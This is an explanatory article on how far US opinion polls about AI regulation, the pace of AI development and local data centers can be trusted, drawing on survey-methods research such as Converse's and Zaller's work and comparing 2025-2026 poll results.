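# How reliable public opinion surveys about AI risk and regulation are

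## What a survey answer about AI can and cannot reveal

Surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) ask people what they expect from the technology, how much it worries them and what they want governments to do about it. Most US surveys in 2025 and 2026 found that large majorities were uneasy about AI and wanted more regulation. Legislators, companies and campaign groups cite these results as evidence of what the public wants. How well the results support that use depends on what people are doing when they answer survey questions, which political scientists were debating decades before anyone polled on AI. Most of their evidence is American and may not apply well to countries with other party systems.

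A typical question comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania. In February and March 2026, it asked 1,330 American adults whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, too much, or about the right amount. Sixty-five percent said "too little", 26% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much", while 1% were not sure. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) chose "too little".

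That 65% may include people who have nothing in common except their answer. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press report on a similar poll, quoted a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job, and a science teacher in Utah who was angry at President Trump for letting AI companies do whatever they want. Both could easily have answered "too little" in the Annenberg survey. So could someone who had never thought about the issue, or someone who had heard a favorite politician call for AI rules the night before.

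### Five ways an answer can mislead

Imagine a senator who reads the 65% and has to vote on a bill requiring safety tests for new AI systems.

Some of the people behind the figure may have had no opinion until the interviewer asked for one. Survey researchers call such an answer a nonattitude. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare attribute it partly to the logic of conversation, in which being asked a question implies that you ought to have an answer. The senator can expect no thanks or anger from these people, whichever way the vote goes. The Center Square (2026), a news service, asked 2,585 registered voters a similar question in June 2026, and 45% said "too little", 23% "about the right amount" and 13% "too much". The remaining fifth or so is at best a rough indication of how many people have no opinion, because the two polls sampled different populations and may have differed in how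 easy they made it to decline.

Other respondents may say something they do not believe. A Democrat who privately thinks the government's approach to AI is about right might still say "too little" to criticize a Republican administration. This is misreporting, or partisan cheerleading. Researchers have modeled it as a tradeoff between the satisfaction of supporting one's side and the desire to be honest. Many adults have a motive to answer this way, since Ortutay and Sanders reported that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. A senator who took such answers as support for a testing bill would be mistaking opposition to the president for support for the bill, and could lose that apparent support when the presidency changed hands.

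The same Democrat could also give the same answer in good faith. Asked about regulation, she remembers the president siding with technology companies, forgets whatever her own state has done, and concludes that government has done too little. Researchers call this congenial inference, which means that party loyalty biases what a person recalls and concludes on the spot, without any intent to mislead. They use "expressive responding" for both this and misreporting, since either way the answer is more partisan than the person's underlying perceptions. The distinction matters a good deal to the senator, because a cheerleader's answer reveals little about how she will judge the bill, while an answer based on congenial inference may predict her judgment rather well. The same bias will probably affect her when she hears how the senator voted.

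The Pew Research Center (2026) reported that in 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, the Republican figure had fallen to 61% and the Democratic figure had risen to 74%. This shift could reflect partisan bias, but it does not prove it, because a person without that bias might also reasonably expect different things from different administrations.

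Voters may sincerely hold opinions they adopted from an elite cue, which is a signal from a politician, party or other prominent figure about which position to take. Those opinions could still change if the leader reverses course. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, a reassessment of his own theory of public opinion, the political scientist Zaller (2012) reviewed evidence that partisans adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when they vote. He suspected that many such opinions are lip service, "more than non-attitudes, but less than real demands".

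Finally, people can sincerely hold a view of their own that has little political effect because they care more about other things. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October 2026 that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, though they ranked the issue behind inflation and the economy. Political scientists call the importance of an issue relative to others its salience. When salience is low, the senator can probably vote against the majority and still be re-elected. But it is risky to infer this from polls, because they can miss opinions that surface later. Zaller's example is President Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would remove him from office if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time did not show that voters were so committed,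 but Zaller thinks Kennedy may well have been right.

### Unstable answers and vague questions

The classic evidence for nonattitudes comes from Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Converse used a panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly. Over four years, Americans answered the same policy questions about every two years, on subjects such as school desegregation, foreign aid and federal housing. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Converse estimated from roll-call votes that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

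Gradual changes of mind don't explain the low agreement. If they did, people's 1958 answers would have predicted their 1960 answers better than their 1956 answers did, but both predicted equally well. Converse argued that only one plausible model fits this pattern, a "black and white" model in which some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers as though at random. Suppose 6 people in 20 have fixed views and 14 toss coins. The 6 always match their earlier answer and 7 of the 14 match by luck, so 13 match whether two years have passed or four. The model fitted almost perfectly on the most abstract question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power, where he put the share of people with real opinions below 20%. It fitted the other questions less well, and there he allowed for a small group who had truly changed their minds.

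Christopher Achen and others replied that the fault lay in the questions. They argued that most people have stable attitudes but must translate them into the vague language of a survey, and do so differently each time. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, summed up the dispute as one between "vague minds" and "vague questions". Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder found support for an important part of the critics' case. When they averaged each person's answers over many questions, so that random errors canceled out, attitudes looked far more stable and coherent. Zaller, whose work they were criticizing, accepted that result.

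Converse had anticipated the objection and tested it. People who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers on it, nearly as stable as party loyalty. People who cared less about the issue answered the same questions less steadily, so wording alone can't easily explain the instability. Vague questions seem to cause much of it and weakly formed opinions a good part of the rest, in proportions that vary by issue.

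Neither account implies that the Annenberg result is only noise. If everyone had answered at random, each of the three options would have drawn about a third of the responses, but one drew 65% and another 8%. People without an opinion could have enlarged the majority only if they tended to choose the same option, which is possible when one option sounds like the prudent choice.

### Answering from what comes to mind

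Zaller rejected both camps' assumption that a person has either one true opinion or none. He set out his own theory in *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion*, a chapter of his book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Its basic unit is the consideration, which is any reason, memory or feeling that pushes a person toward one answer. He argued that most people have considerations on both sides of most issues. The model has three steps.

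In the Receive-Accept-Sample model of survey answers, people first receive messages from the news and from politicians. Those who follow politics closely receive more of them, though a heavily publicized message reaches nearly everyone. People then accept or reject each message depending on how it fits their values and party loyalties. For example, a Republican who hears a Democratic governor warn about AI may discount the warning if she knows enough to notice that it comes from a Democrat. The messages she accepts become considerations she can draw on later. When a pollster calls, she bases her answer on a sample of these considerations, and those she has thought about recently are more likely to come to mind.

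Evidence for the sampling step comes from a two-wave survey in 1987, in which interviewers asked standard policy questions and had people talk about what the questions brought to mind. Among people prompted to think before answering, about two-thirds gave reasons on both sides of an issue over two conversations a month apart. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, describe a teacher who wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and never mentioned schools. The paper also cites a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans would let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those first asked about letting American reporters into Russia. The earlier question had presumably brought fairness to mind.

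Zaller and Feldman acknowledged in 1987 that the interviews could not distinguish people who were torn from people who mentioned several ideas only because someone had invited them to talk.

Suppose a woman has five considerations about regulating AI. Three favor it: her brother's job looks insecure, she worries about her children using chatbots, and she distrusts large technology companies. Two count against it: she thinks regulators are slow, and she does not want China to get ahead. If she answers by sampling one consideration at random, she says yes to regulation 60% of the time. Zaller's 1992 book gives the probability of a liberal answer as L/(L + C), where L and C are the numbers of liberal and conservative considerations available in her mind, which here is 3/(3 + 2).

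If a pollster asks her twice, the chance that her answers match is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. She would look almost like one of Converse's coin-tossers, although she has real thoughts about AI and none of them has changed. A poll of 1,000 people like her would find about 600 in favor each time, even though about 240 would have switched from yes to no and another 240 from no to yes.

Assuming that people draw on a single consideration is a simplification, but perhaps a reasonable one for an issue they seldom think about. The 1987 data somewhat favored the view that one dominant consideration settles most answers, while in the 1992 version of the theory people average over however many come to mind. The woman in the example would answer more consistently if she gave the question more thought. If three of her five considerations came to mind and she went with the majority, she would say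 yes 70% of the time, and if all five came to mind she would always say yes.

News could also shift her answers without persuading her of anything. If a week of stories about layoffs made her brother's job twice as likely to come to mind as any other consideration, her chance of saying yes would rise from 60% to 67%. That is about the size of the increase Navigator Research found over ten months. We can't tell from the topline alone whether Americans had acquired new reasons for regulating AI or were thinking more often of the reasons they already had.

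The accepting step has less support than the sampling step. In *The RAS Model*, Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) tested it on Canada's 1988 election, which was fought mainly over a free trade agreement with the United States. As the theory predicts, 65% of the most politically aware third of voters knew where the parties stood, compared with 30% of the least aware third. But among voters who had received the parties' messages, the more aware were no better than the rest at matching their opinion on the agreement to their values and party. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that in a heated campaign, everyone who hears the parties can make that connection. If that holds more widely, people who pay little attention to politics could still divide by party over AI once the parties argued about it enough for them to hear.

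### Reliability, validity and kinds of question

A survey question is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its users say it measures. Annenberg's regulation question has been reliable, at least in its overall result. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,320 adults said "too little" when the center asked again in June and July. The center described that as unchanged, and chance alone could produce a three-point gap between two samples of that size. But this consistency doesn't show that the question is valid, since two-thirds of respondents could give the same answer every time more because they distrust Washington than because they want new rules.

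In Zaller and Feldman's interviews, when people explained themselves right after answering, the balance of their reasons correlated with their answers at between 0.67 and 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect match. The answers were therefore good indicators of what was on people's minds at that moment, but the teacher's reversal suggests they were poorer indicators of everything those people thought about the issue.

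Validity also depends on what the person reading the poll wants to know. *How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025), a draft political science paper, notes that standard theory counts an answer as valid only if it truthfully reports the belief or attitude the researcher wanted to measure. The paper argues that people also use answers to do things, such as showing loyalty to a group or resisting a researcher they think is biased. On that view, someone who says "too little" to rebuke the White House has communicated something real, and the senator's only mistake is to read the rebuke as support for safety tests.

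How researchers can check a survey answer depends on the kind of question. They can immediately score answers to factual questions, such as whether Congress has passed a particular bill. They can score forecasts once the date arrives, but only if the question named an observable outcome. Annenberg asked what effect AI would have on the effectiveness of government over the next ten years, and 24% expected a positive effect, 31% a negative one and 28% an even balance, while 17% were not sure. Researchers won't be able to score these forecasts even after ten years, because "somewhat negative" is not an observable outcome. Questions about policy preferences, such as whether companies should have to test their AI systems, have no correct answer.

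The question of whether government has done too little presupposes some knowledge of what government has done, which is a matter of fact, and asks whether that is enough, which is a preference. People can answer without that knowledge, and the topline percentage does not show how many did so.

This limits how researchers can test whether answers are sincere. For factual questions, they can pay people for correct answers and see whether partisan answers change. In 2012 Zaller noted that no one had shown that incentives narrow party differences on policy preferences. Such an experiment is difficult to design because policy preferences have no correct answer to reward.

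## What AI polls report and how steady the numbers are

Readers can check whether different pollsters get similar answers to similar questions and whether one pollster's results stay similar over time, even though policy preferences themselves can't be marked right or wrong. The American polls of 2026 do fairly well on both checks, with some large exceptions.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives full results for the center's spring and summer surveys. The center asked about regulation, AI's impact on the country over the next ten years, and whether people would support or oppose "the construction of new data centers in your area". Gallup (2026) asked about "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". For the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project*, researchers at the University of Virginia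 used nearly the same wording as Gallup.

The longest-running question, in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research on the pace of AI development. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports a University of Southern California (USC) survey on regulation.

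| Subject | Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government regulation of AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb. 17–Mar. 20; June 16–July 19 | 1,330; 1,320 | Too little: 65%, then 68% |
| Government regulation of AI | USC (Millman) | October | 2,980 | Too little: 76% |
| Pace of AI development | AP-NORC (Labow) | Sept. 24–28 | 2,140 | Too quick: 64%; too slow: 8% |
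| AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | June 22–28 | 3,488 | More concerned: 52%; more excited: 9%; equally both: 37% |
| AI's impact on the US over ten years | Annenberg Public Policy Center | As above | As above | Negative: 42%, then 39%; positive: 17%, then 18% |
| Local data centers | Gallup | Mar. 2–18 | 1,000 | Oppose: 71%; favor: 27% |
| Local data centers | Annenberg Public Policy Center | As above | As above | Oppose: 49%, then 61%; support: 21%, then 14% |
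| Local data centers | National Security Institute | Between June and October | 3,200 | Oppose: 65% |

### Agreement between pollsters

Pollsters mostly agree on which opinion about AI is more common, but they agree much less on the size of its lead. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five high-quality surveys of general attitudes in November and found more negative than positive views in all five.

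Much of the disagreement between polls comes from people who take no side. Gallup found 71% opposed to a local data center in March, while Annenberg found 49% in almost the same weeks. Annenberg offered "neither" as an answer, which 30% chose, while Gallup offered no middle position. Among people who did take a side, the results were nearly the same, with 70% opposed in Annenberg's survey and 72% in Gallup's. It is unclear whether the 30% who chose "neither" have an opinion.

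The same adjustment brings two polls on the pace of AI closer together. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people through online panels in March and found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast, seven points lower than AP-NORC found in September. But Blue Rose let people say they were not sure, and 15% did. Among people who gave an answer, the figures are 67% for Blue Rose and about 66% for AP-NORC. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll from May.

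Results on regulation are harder to reconcile. Support for more regulation was 68% in Annenberg's poll, 66% in Navigator Research's and 76% in USC's, but only 45% in The Center Square's June poll of registered voters. Excluding respondents who chose none of the three answers raises The Center Square's figure only to 56%, still 20 points below USC's. A senator can safely say that many more Americans want more regulation than want less, but these polls don't establish whether the share who want more is three-quarters or not much over half.

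Questions about people's general mood give the least consistent results. Blue Rose found slightly more optimists (44%) than pessimists (41%) about AI's future development. Two months later, YouGov found twice as many pessimists (51%) as optimists (25%) about its effects on society. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. That gap is much smaller than Pew's, where concerned respondents outnumbered excited ones by almost six to one.

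Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) suggest why in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 2,519 adults online in October 2025 and asked about risks and benefits separately, on five-point scales. For society as a whole, 49% chose one of the top two points for risk and 26% for benefit, yet 61% at least somewhat supported research involving AI. Many people evidently see both risks and benefits, and their overall answer probably depends on which of these a question brings to mind.

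### Agreement over time

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on American and European attitudes, lists a lack of high-quality tracking studies among the field's main gaps. Pew's series is one of the few that go back before chatbots became popular. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, in a survey that began less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It rose to 52% by August 2023, as most people were hearing about chatbots for the first time. It has hardly moved since, at 51%, 50% and 52% in the next three summers, although AI systems have improved enormously.

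This could mean that opinion has settled, or that Pew's question is poor at registering further change. Pew asks which feeling is stronger, so someone who was slightly worried in 2023 and is alarmed in 2026 would give the same answer both times. Pew did find movement on jobs. The share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Pew also noted that concern among young adults had continued to climb, which the overall figure doesn't show.

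Some other series have moved a lot. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) tracks whether voters think programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. "Good" led by one point in June 2023 and by 20 points in July 2025, but the two answers were tied at 39% by March 2026. Pew's figure barely changed between the summers of 2023 and 2025. Perhaps people grew fonder of chatbots while remaining uneasy about AI in general. Still, a legislator would be unwise to rely on an opinion that can shift this much within three years.

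Navigator's six-point rise in support for regulation is weaker evidence of change because it starts from a December 2025 survey of 1,000 registered voters (Navigator Research, 2026), and two samples of that size can differ by four or five points by chance. Navigator found a clearer shift in general attitudes. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that between December and September, unfavorable views of AI rose from 41% to 51% and favorable views fell from 49% to 42%.

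Annenberg found no such decline between spring and summer. Both findings could be right if the decline came before Annenberg's first survey or after its second. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which describes a poll from late September, gives some support to the second possibility.

### The same people interviewed twice

These comparisons are all between totals, which can hold steady while many people switch sides. Only a panel study, which surveys the same people more than once, can show how often that happens. Annenberg's two surveys effectively form one, since 1,241 of the 1,320 people in the summer survey had also answered in the spring.

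Among those 1,241 people, the share saying "too little" rose by 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to +7.1. The data are compatible with no change or with a rise of up to about seven points in four months, though the center describes demand for regulation as unchanged.

Annenberg's topline report gives the net change but not how many people switched. Readers can estimate that number from the margin of error. If each person scores +1 for starting to say "too little", −1 for stopping, and 0 otherwise, the average score is the net change, 3.4 points. The variance of the scores equals the share of people who switched in either direction minus the square of the net change, so a wider margin of error implies more switchers.

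The estimate must also account for weighting, which increased the variance in the full survey by a factor of 1.67. If the same factor applies here, about 27% of people switched. Roughly 15% began saying "too little" and 12% stopped, so the total stayed nearly steady even though many people changed their answers.

The center published correlations between people's spring and summer answers to several questions, though not the one on regulation. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country, 0.55 for local data centers, and 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month. People were therefore about as consistent in predicting AI's effects as in reporting their own recent behavior, which may have changed between the interviews. The 0.64 probably overstates their consistency slightly, because it leaves out about 150 panel members, presumably those who said they were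 not sure at least once, who are the most likely to have no opinion.

These figures can be roughly compared with Converse's. If opinions follow a bell curve and people are split at the middle into two equal groups, correlations of 0.55 and 0.64 mean that about 14 people in 20 would be in the same group both times. Converse's typical result was 13 in 20, and random answers would give 10. Four months is much shorter than Converse's two years, but he found that the length of the interval made little difference. By this measure, opinions about AI are only slightly steadier than the ones that led him to doubt whether most people had opinions at all.

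People's answers to different questions about AI are related. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 83% of people who expected AI's impact to be very negative said government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. If people had answered at random, the two shares would have been about the same. People seem to have a general leaning about AI that shapes what they say about regulation, even if many shift their answers by a step or two between interviews.

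### Why opposition to data centers rose

By the same estimate, about 26% of panel members moved into or out of opposition to a local data center between spring and summer, nearly the same share as switched on regulation. But roughly 19% joined the opposition and only 7% left it, a net rise of 12 points. Unstable answers can't explain that rise if people are answering at random, or from whichever consideration comes to mind out of an unchanged mix, because switches in each direction would then roughly cancel out.

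Growing negativity about AI in general doesn't explain the increase in strong opposition to local data centers either. That opposition rose from 31% to 44%, but in the same interviews, the share expecting AI to have a "very negative" impact on the country went from 22% to 21%. People had room to become more negative about AI's impact, because that question also has graded answers.

The most likely explanation is that people were responding to events involving data centers. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) mentions protests in dozens of states and pauses on permits for large data centers in New York and Texas. Navigator found a similar change in its own surveys, where opposition to a data center in the respondent's community rose from 32% in December 2025 to 58% in September. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition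 rose by 8 to 16 points in every age group. That pattern would fit Zaller's view that heavily publicized messages reach even people who pay little attention to politics.

An opinion that responds to events can still be shallow. In Zaller's model, a summer of stories about water shortages and electricity bills would raise opposition by bringing those worries to mind, and some of that opposition would fade once the stories stopped. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) described voters' views in June as "deeply fluid". The firm was writing for Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in showing that clean energy could win voters over, but the comparison with nuclear power supports its description. Gallup has asked a parallel question about local nuclear plants in six surveys since 2001. Opposition has stayed between 53% and 63%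 and has never moved by more than eight points between consecutive surveys. A 12-point move in four months suggests that many people are still making up their minds about data centers.

The opposition also seems to be more than a passing impression. Support for local data centers fell from 21% to 14% in Annenberg's surveys. This loss of supporters accounted for more than half of the net shift toward opposition, and a shrinking middle group accounted for the rest. Opponents also gave specific reasons. When asked an open-ended question in April, half of them mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth mentioned effects on local quality of life, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. The opposition had not subsided by October, when ABC News reported that about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centers in the country and even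 more opposed them in their own communities. Polls taken after data centers have been out of the news for a while will better test whether the opposition lasts.

It is less clear what the opponents object to. Relatively few of Gallup's respondents mentioned AI itself. But the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The researchers concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, while their answers about data centers reflect their judgment of the AI industry as a whole.

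If that is right, one might expect views of AI to have worsened along with views of data centers, but in Annenberg's panel they did not. The two findings are compatible if people distinguish the companies from the technology, which seems plausible. In USC's survey, 71% said they did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society when developing data centers.

Answers to Annenberg's general questions about AI did not become more negative, even though months of bad news about data centers gave people fresh reasons to think badly of it. If people had been answering with whatever was on their minds, those answers should have become more negative too. This suggests that expectations about AI depend on something more lasting than the latest headlines, at least over four months. But people may have thought of the bad news as being about electricity and water, and never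 connected it with a question about the country's next ten years.

### People who use AI

People who use AI tend to view it more favorably, but they oppose local data centers almost as often as nonusers do. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its impact on the country to be negative, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users (those who had used it many times or almost every day). The center reports that the difference remained after it accounted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. How much people had heard about AI did not predict their outlook once the researchers also accounted for how much they used it. Opposition to a local data center was 64% among nonusers and 60% among both light and heavy users.

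Experience with AI may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid using it, and these comparisons can't separate the two explanations. The size of the difference is also uncertain. In the spring, nonusers were 12 points more likely than heavy users to expect a negative impact, and in the summer they were 25 points more likely. Annenberg interviewed about 200 nonusers in the spring and 250 in the summer, and some people moved from one group to another in between.

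Heavy users of AI want more regulation nearly as often as nonusers. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of heavy users said government had done too little, compared with 71% of nonusers. USC found 73% among daily users and 76% among nonusers. Among heavy users, opposition to a local data center rose from 48% to 60% between spring and summer, about as much as it did among people who never use AI, which gives little reason to expect opposition to fade as more people take up AI.

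## How question wording, pollsters and samples change the results

Two polls from 2025 seem to contradict each other. That spring, the polling company Ipsos (2025) asked roughly 1,000 Americans whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". They split almost evenly, with 42% agreeing and 41% disagreeing. In June, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 adults how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

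Other answers in the Ipsos survey resolve much of the conflict. Of the same Americans, 64% agreed that AI products made them nervous and 38% agreed that they made them excited. People could agree with both statements, whereas Pew asked which feeling was stronger. Pew's 10% is therefore the share who were more excited than concerned, not the share who felt excited at all. Another 38% told Pew they were equally concerned and excited, so nearly half were at least as excited as they were concerned.

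Both pollsters found more worry than enthusiasm. The even split on benefits means some people think AI products are worth having despite being nervous about them. At least 6% of Ipsos's respondents must have held both views, since 64% and 42% add up to 106%, and the real overlap is probably much larger.

Ipsos also asked people to judge AI when many of them could not identify where it is used. Only 44% of its American respondents agreed that they knew which products and services use AI, and 40% disagreed.

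### Personal use and effects on society

The research firm Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to 500 American adults on October 30, 2025, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been picturing when they answered (*What Do People Really Think About AI?*). Most had thought only about their own use, such as whether AI helped them find information or save time, and 62% of them said the benefits were greater, while 10% disagreed. The other 36% of the sample had also considered society, often mentioning lost jobs or privacy. Only 31% of that group said the benefits were greater, and 39% disagreed.

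The difference is too large to be luck, even with groups of roughly 320 and 180 people. But nobody assigned people to the groups at random, and the interviewer asked for explanations only after people had given their verdict. Some may have already disliked AI and mentioned society to justify that view. To learn whether thinking about society lowers people's opinion of AI, researchers would have to prompt a random half of respondents to think about society before they answered. Second Raven also has a commercial interest, because it promotes the kind of AI interview it says pollsters need.

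The firm called its overall result "familiar", but 50% agreed with the statement and 20% disagreed, about half the share who disagreed when Ipsos used the same wording. The sample, the answer options or the seven months between the surveys must also have made a difference.

Responses about AI's impact can vary with whether the question asks about daily life or society. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens about AI's impact on many areas of life. On the ease and convenience of daily activities, 41% said the impact had been positive and 24% said negative. In the same survey, 24% of the same respondents said the impact on American society in general had been positive and 44% said negative. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) describes a similar divide across six countries. Optimists about personal benefits outnumbered pessimists in four of them, but pessimists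 about society outnumbered optimists in three, including the United States.

A pollster can therefore get a more favorable result by asking about personal use. When YouGov asked people which view of AI's benefits and drawbacks "for society" came closest to their own, 25% said the benefits were greater, 36% said the drawbacks were, 20% said they were about equal and 19% did not know. That is clearly less favorable than the tie Ipsos found, but YouGov's question differed from Ipsos's in form as well as subject.

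### Agreement bias, missing options and leading statements

Ipsos asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, whereas YouGov let them choose between opposing views. People tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, especially when they know little about the subject. Survey researchers call this acquiescence or agreement bias.

In Britain, YouGov measured people's tendency to agree with survey statements by giving random groups different versions of a question about the war in Ukraine. When people could agree or disagree that the government was not doing enough to help Ukrainians, 24% agreed. When they could choose between "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", 17% chose "too little". YouGov put the bias at five to seven points, though some of that may come from the middle option, which only the second version had. A bias of that size hardly matters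 when one side leads by 50 points, but it could easily have turned a modest lead for the view that AI has more drawbacks than benefits into the tie Ipsos found.

American data on AI show a similar pattern. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters five anonymous quotations from public figures. Forty-four percent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man". Even the least popular quotation, in which the investor Marc Andreessen said AI is quite possibly the best thing civilization has created, drew slightly more agreement (32%) than disagreement (31%). Some of this could reflect mixed feelings, but a reader who saw the result for only one quotation would be misled.

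The bias may also inflate figures on the most alarming risks. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023, 48% of Americans agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 57% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI. When YouGov asked people in 2025 to choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, 16% chose AI and 55% chose nuclear war. The list probably understates concern, since someone might think AI fairly likely to cause extinction but consider three other causes likelier. Neither the 48% nor the 16% is a good estimate of how many Americans expect AI to cause human extinction.

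Researchers can reduce agreement bias by asking about the same policy in both directions. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement was "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", and another was the same sentence with "oppose" in place of "support". The researchers reversed the scores on the second statement (1 became 7, 2 became 6) before averaging.

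Suppose a man's real position is a 5, but he adds a point to every answer because he likes to agree. He gives the first statement a 6 and the second a 4 instead of a 3. Reversing the 4 leaves it at 4, so the two scores average 5, his real position. The researchers' scale had another statement in favor of slowing AI, with no opposite to balance it, so a third of the bias would remain. All three statements in their scale for banning advanced AI began "I support", so the whole bias would remain.

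Agree/disagree questions do not always produce higher figures than other formats. Voice of the People, a nonprofit that compiles polls on policy, lists an April 2025 survey by the University of Massachusetts Amherst in which 58% agreed that AI "should be strictly regulated by the government". That is lower than the 65% who told Annenberg a year later that government had done too little. The word "strictly" probably reduced agreement.

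Leaving out an answer option can distort a result more than agreement bias does. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which advocates tighter oversight of AI, polled 1,053 people online during the Biden presidency. It asked whether progress in AI should go faster or slower, and 83% said slower. Respondents could not answer that the pace was about right or that they had no view. In the same poll, only 50% agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", while 33% disagreed and 17% were not sure. Some drop was to be expected, because that statement is stronger than saying progress should be slower.

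Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which gave respondents more options, reports that 49% of Americans in 2023 thought AI development was too fast, 2.5% thought it was too slow, 30% thought the pace was fine and 19% were uncertain. If AIPI's respondents had similar views, about half of them had to pick a side they would not otherwise have taken, and roughly seven in ten of those picked "slower", which would explain the 83%. The senator deciding on a testing bill can trust both surveys on which side is larger, but should not read the 83% as the share of Americans who want AI to slow down.

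A leading question gives people a reason to choose one answer and no reason to choose the other. YouGov tested this in Britain with a question about leaving the European Convention on Human Rights. When the question gave no reasons, support for leaving trailed support for staying by 28 points. The gap narrowed to 3 points with a statement that leaving would help the country control who comes in, and widened to 40 points with a statement that staying would protect people's rights.

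A leading question produced one of the best-known early survey results on AI. YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults in April that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause in some AI development, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". The question mentioned no opposing view. Sixty-nine percent supported a six-month pause and 13% opposed it.

This time the slanted introduction seems to have made little difference. YouGov repeated the question later that month with three random groups. Support was 58% with no introduction, 61% with the original one and 60% with one that also gave the critics' side. Support had been 69% with the original wording earlier in the month, so the timing or the sample mattered more than the introduction. A leading statement may have little effect when it gives a reason people would have thought of anyway. The dangers of AI were in the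 news that spring, whereas few Britons were probably thinking about the human rights convention when they were asked about it.

### What people know about data centers

Questions about data centers should be especially sensitive to wording if unfamiliarity makes people easier to lead. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports a POLITICO poll of 2,093 adults from January 2026. Roughly a quarter did not know what a data center was or gave a wrong answer about its main function. Fifteen percent chose wrong descriptions, such as a place where the public can play virtual reality games or a factory that makes phones and computers. After several more questions about data centers, only 21% said they were very confident in their answers.

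Many of these people would still have had an opinion to report. In POLITICO's poll, 37% supported a new data center within three miles of their home, 28% opposed one and 36% took neither side. A few weeks later, Annenberg found 21% in support and 49% opposed. Excluding people in the middle helped reconcile Gallup's and Annenberg's results, but it doesn't reconcile these. Of those who took a side, 57% were supporters in POLITICO's poll and 30% in Annenberg's.

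Timing may explain part of this. Navigator found 32% opposition in December 2025, close to POLITICO's figure, so opposition may have begun rising before Annenberg's first survey. Wording probably contributed too. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) describes a question about "AI data centers being built close to where people live", which 52% did not support. Plautz and Marshall found that national support also fell when a question named President Trump and tied the construction to AI.

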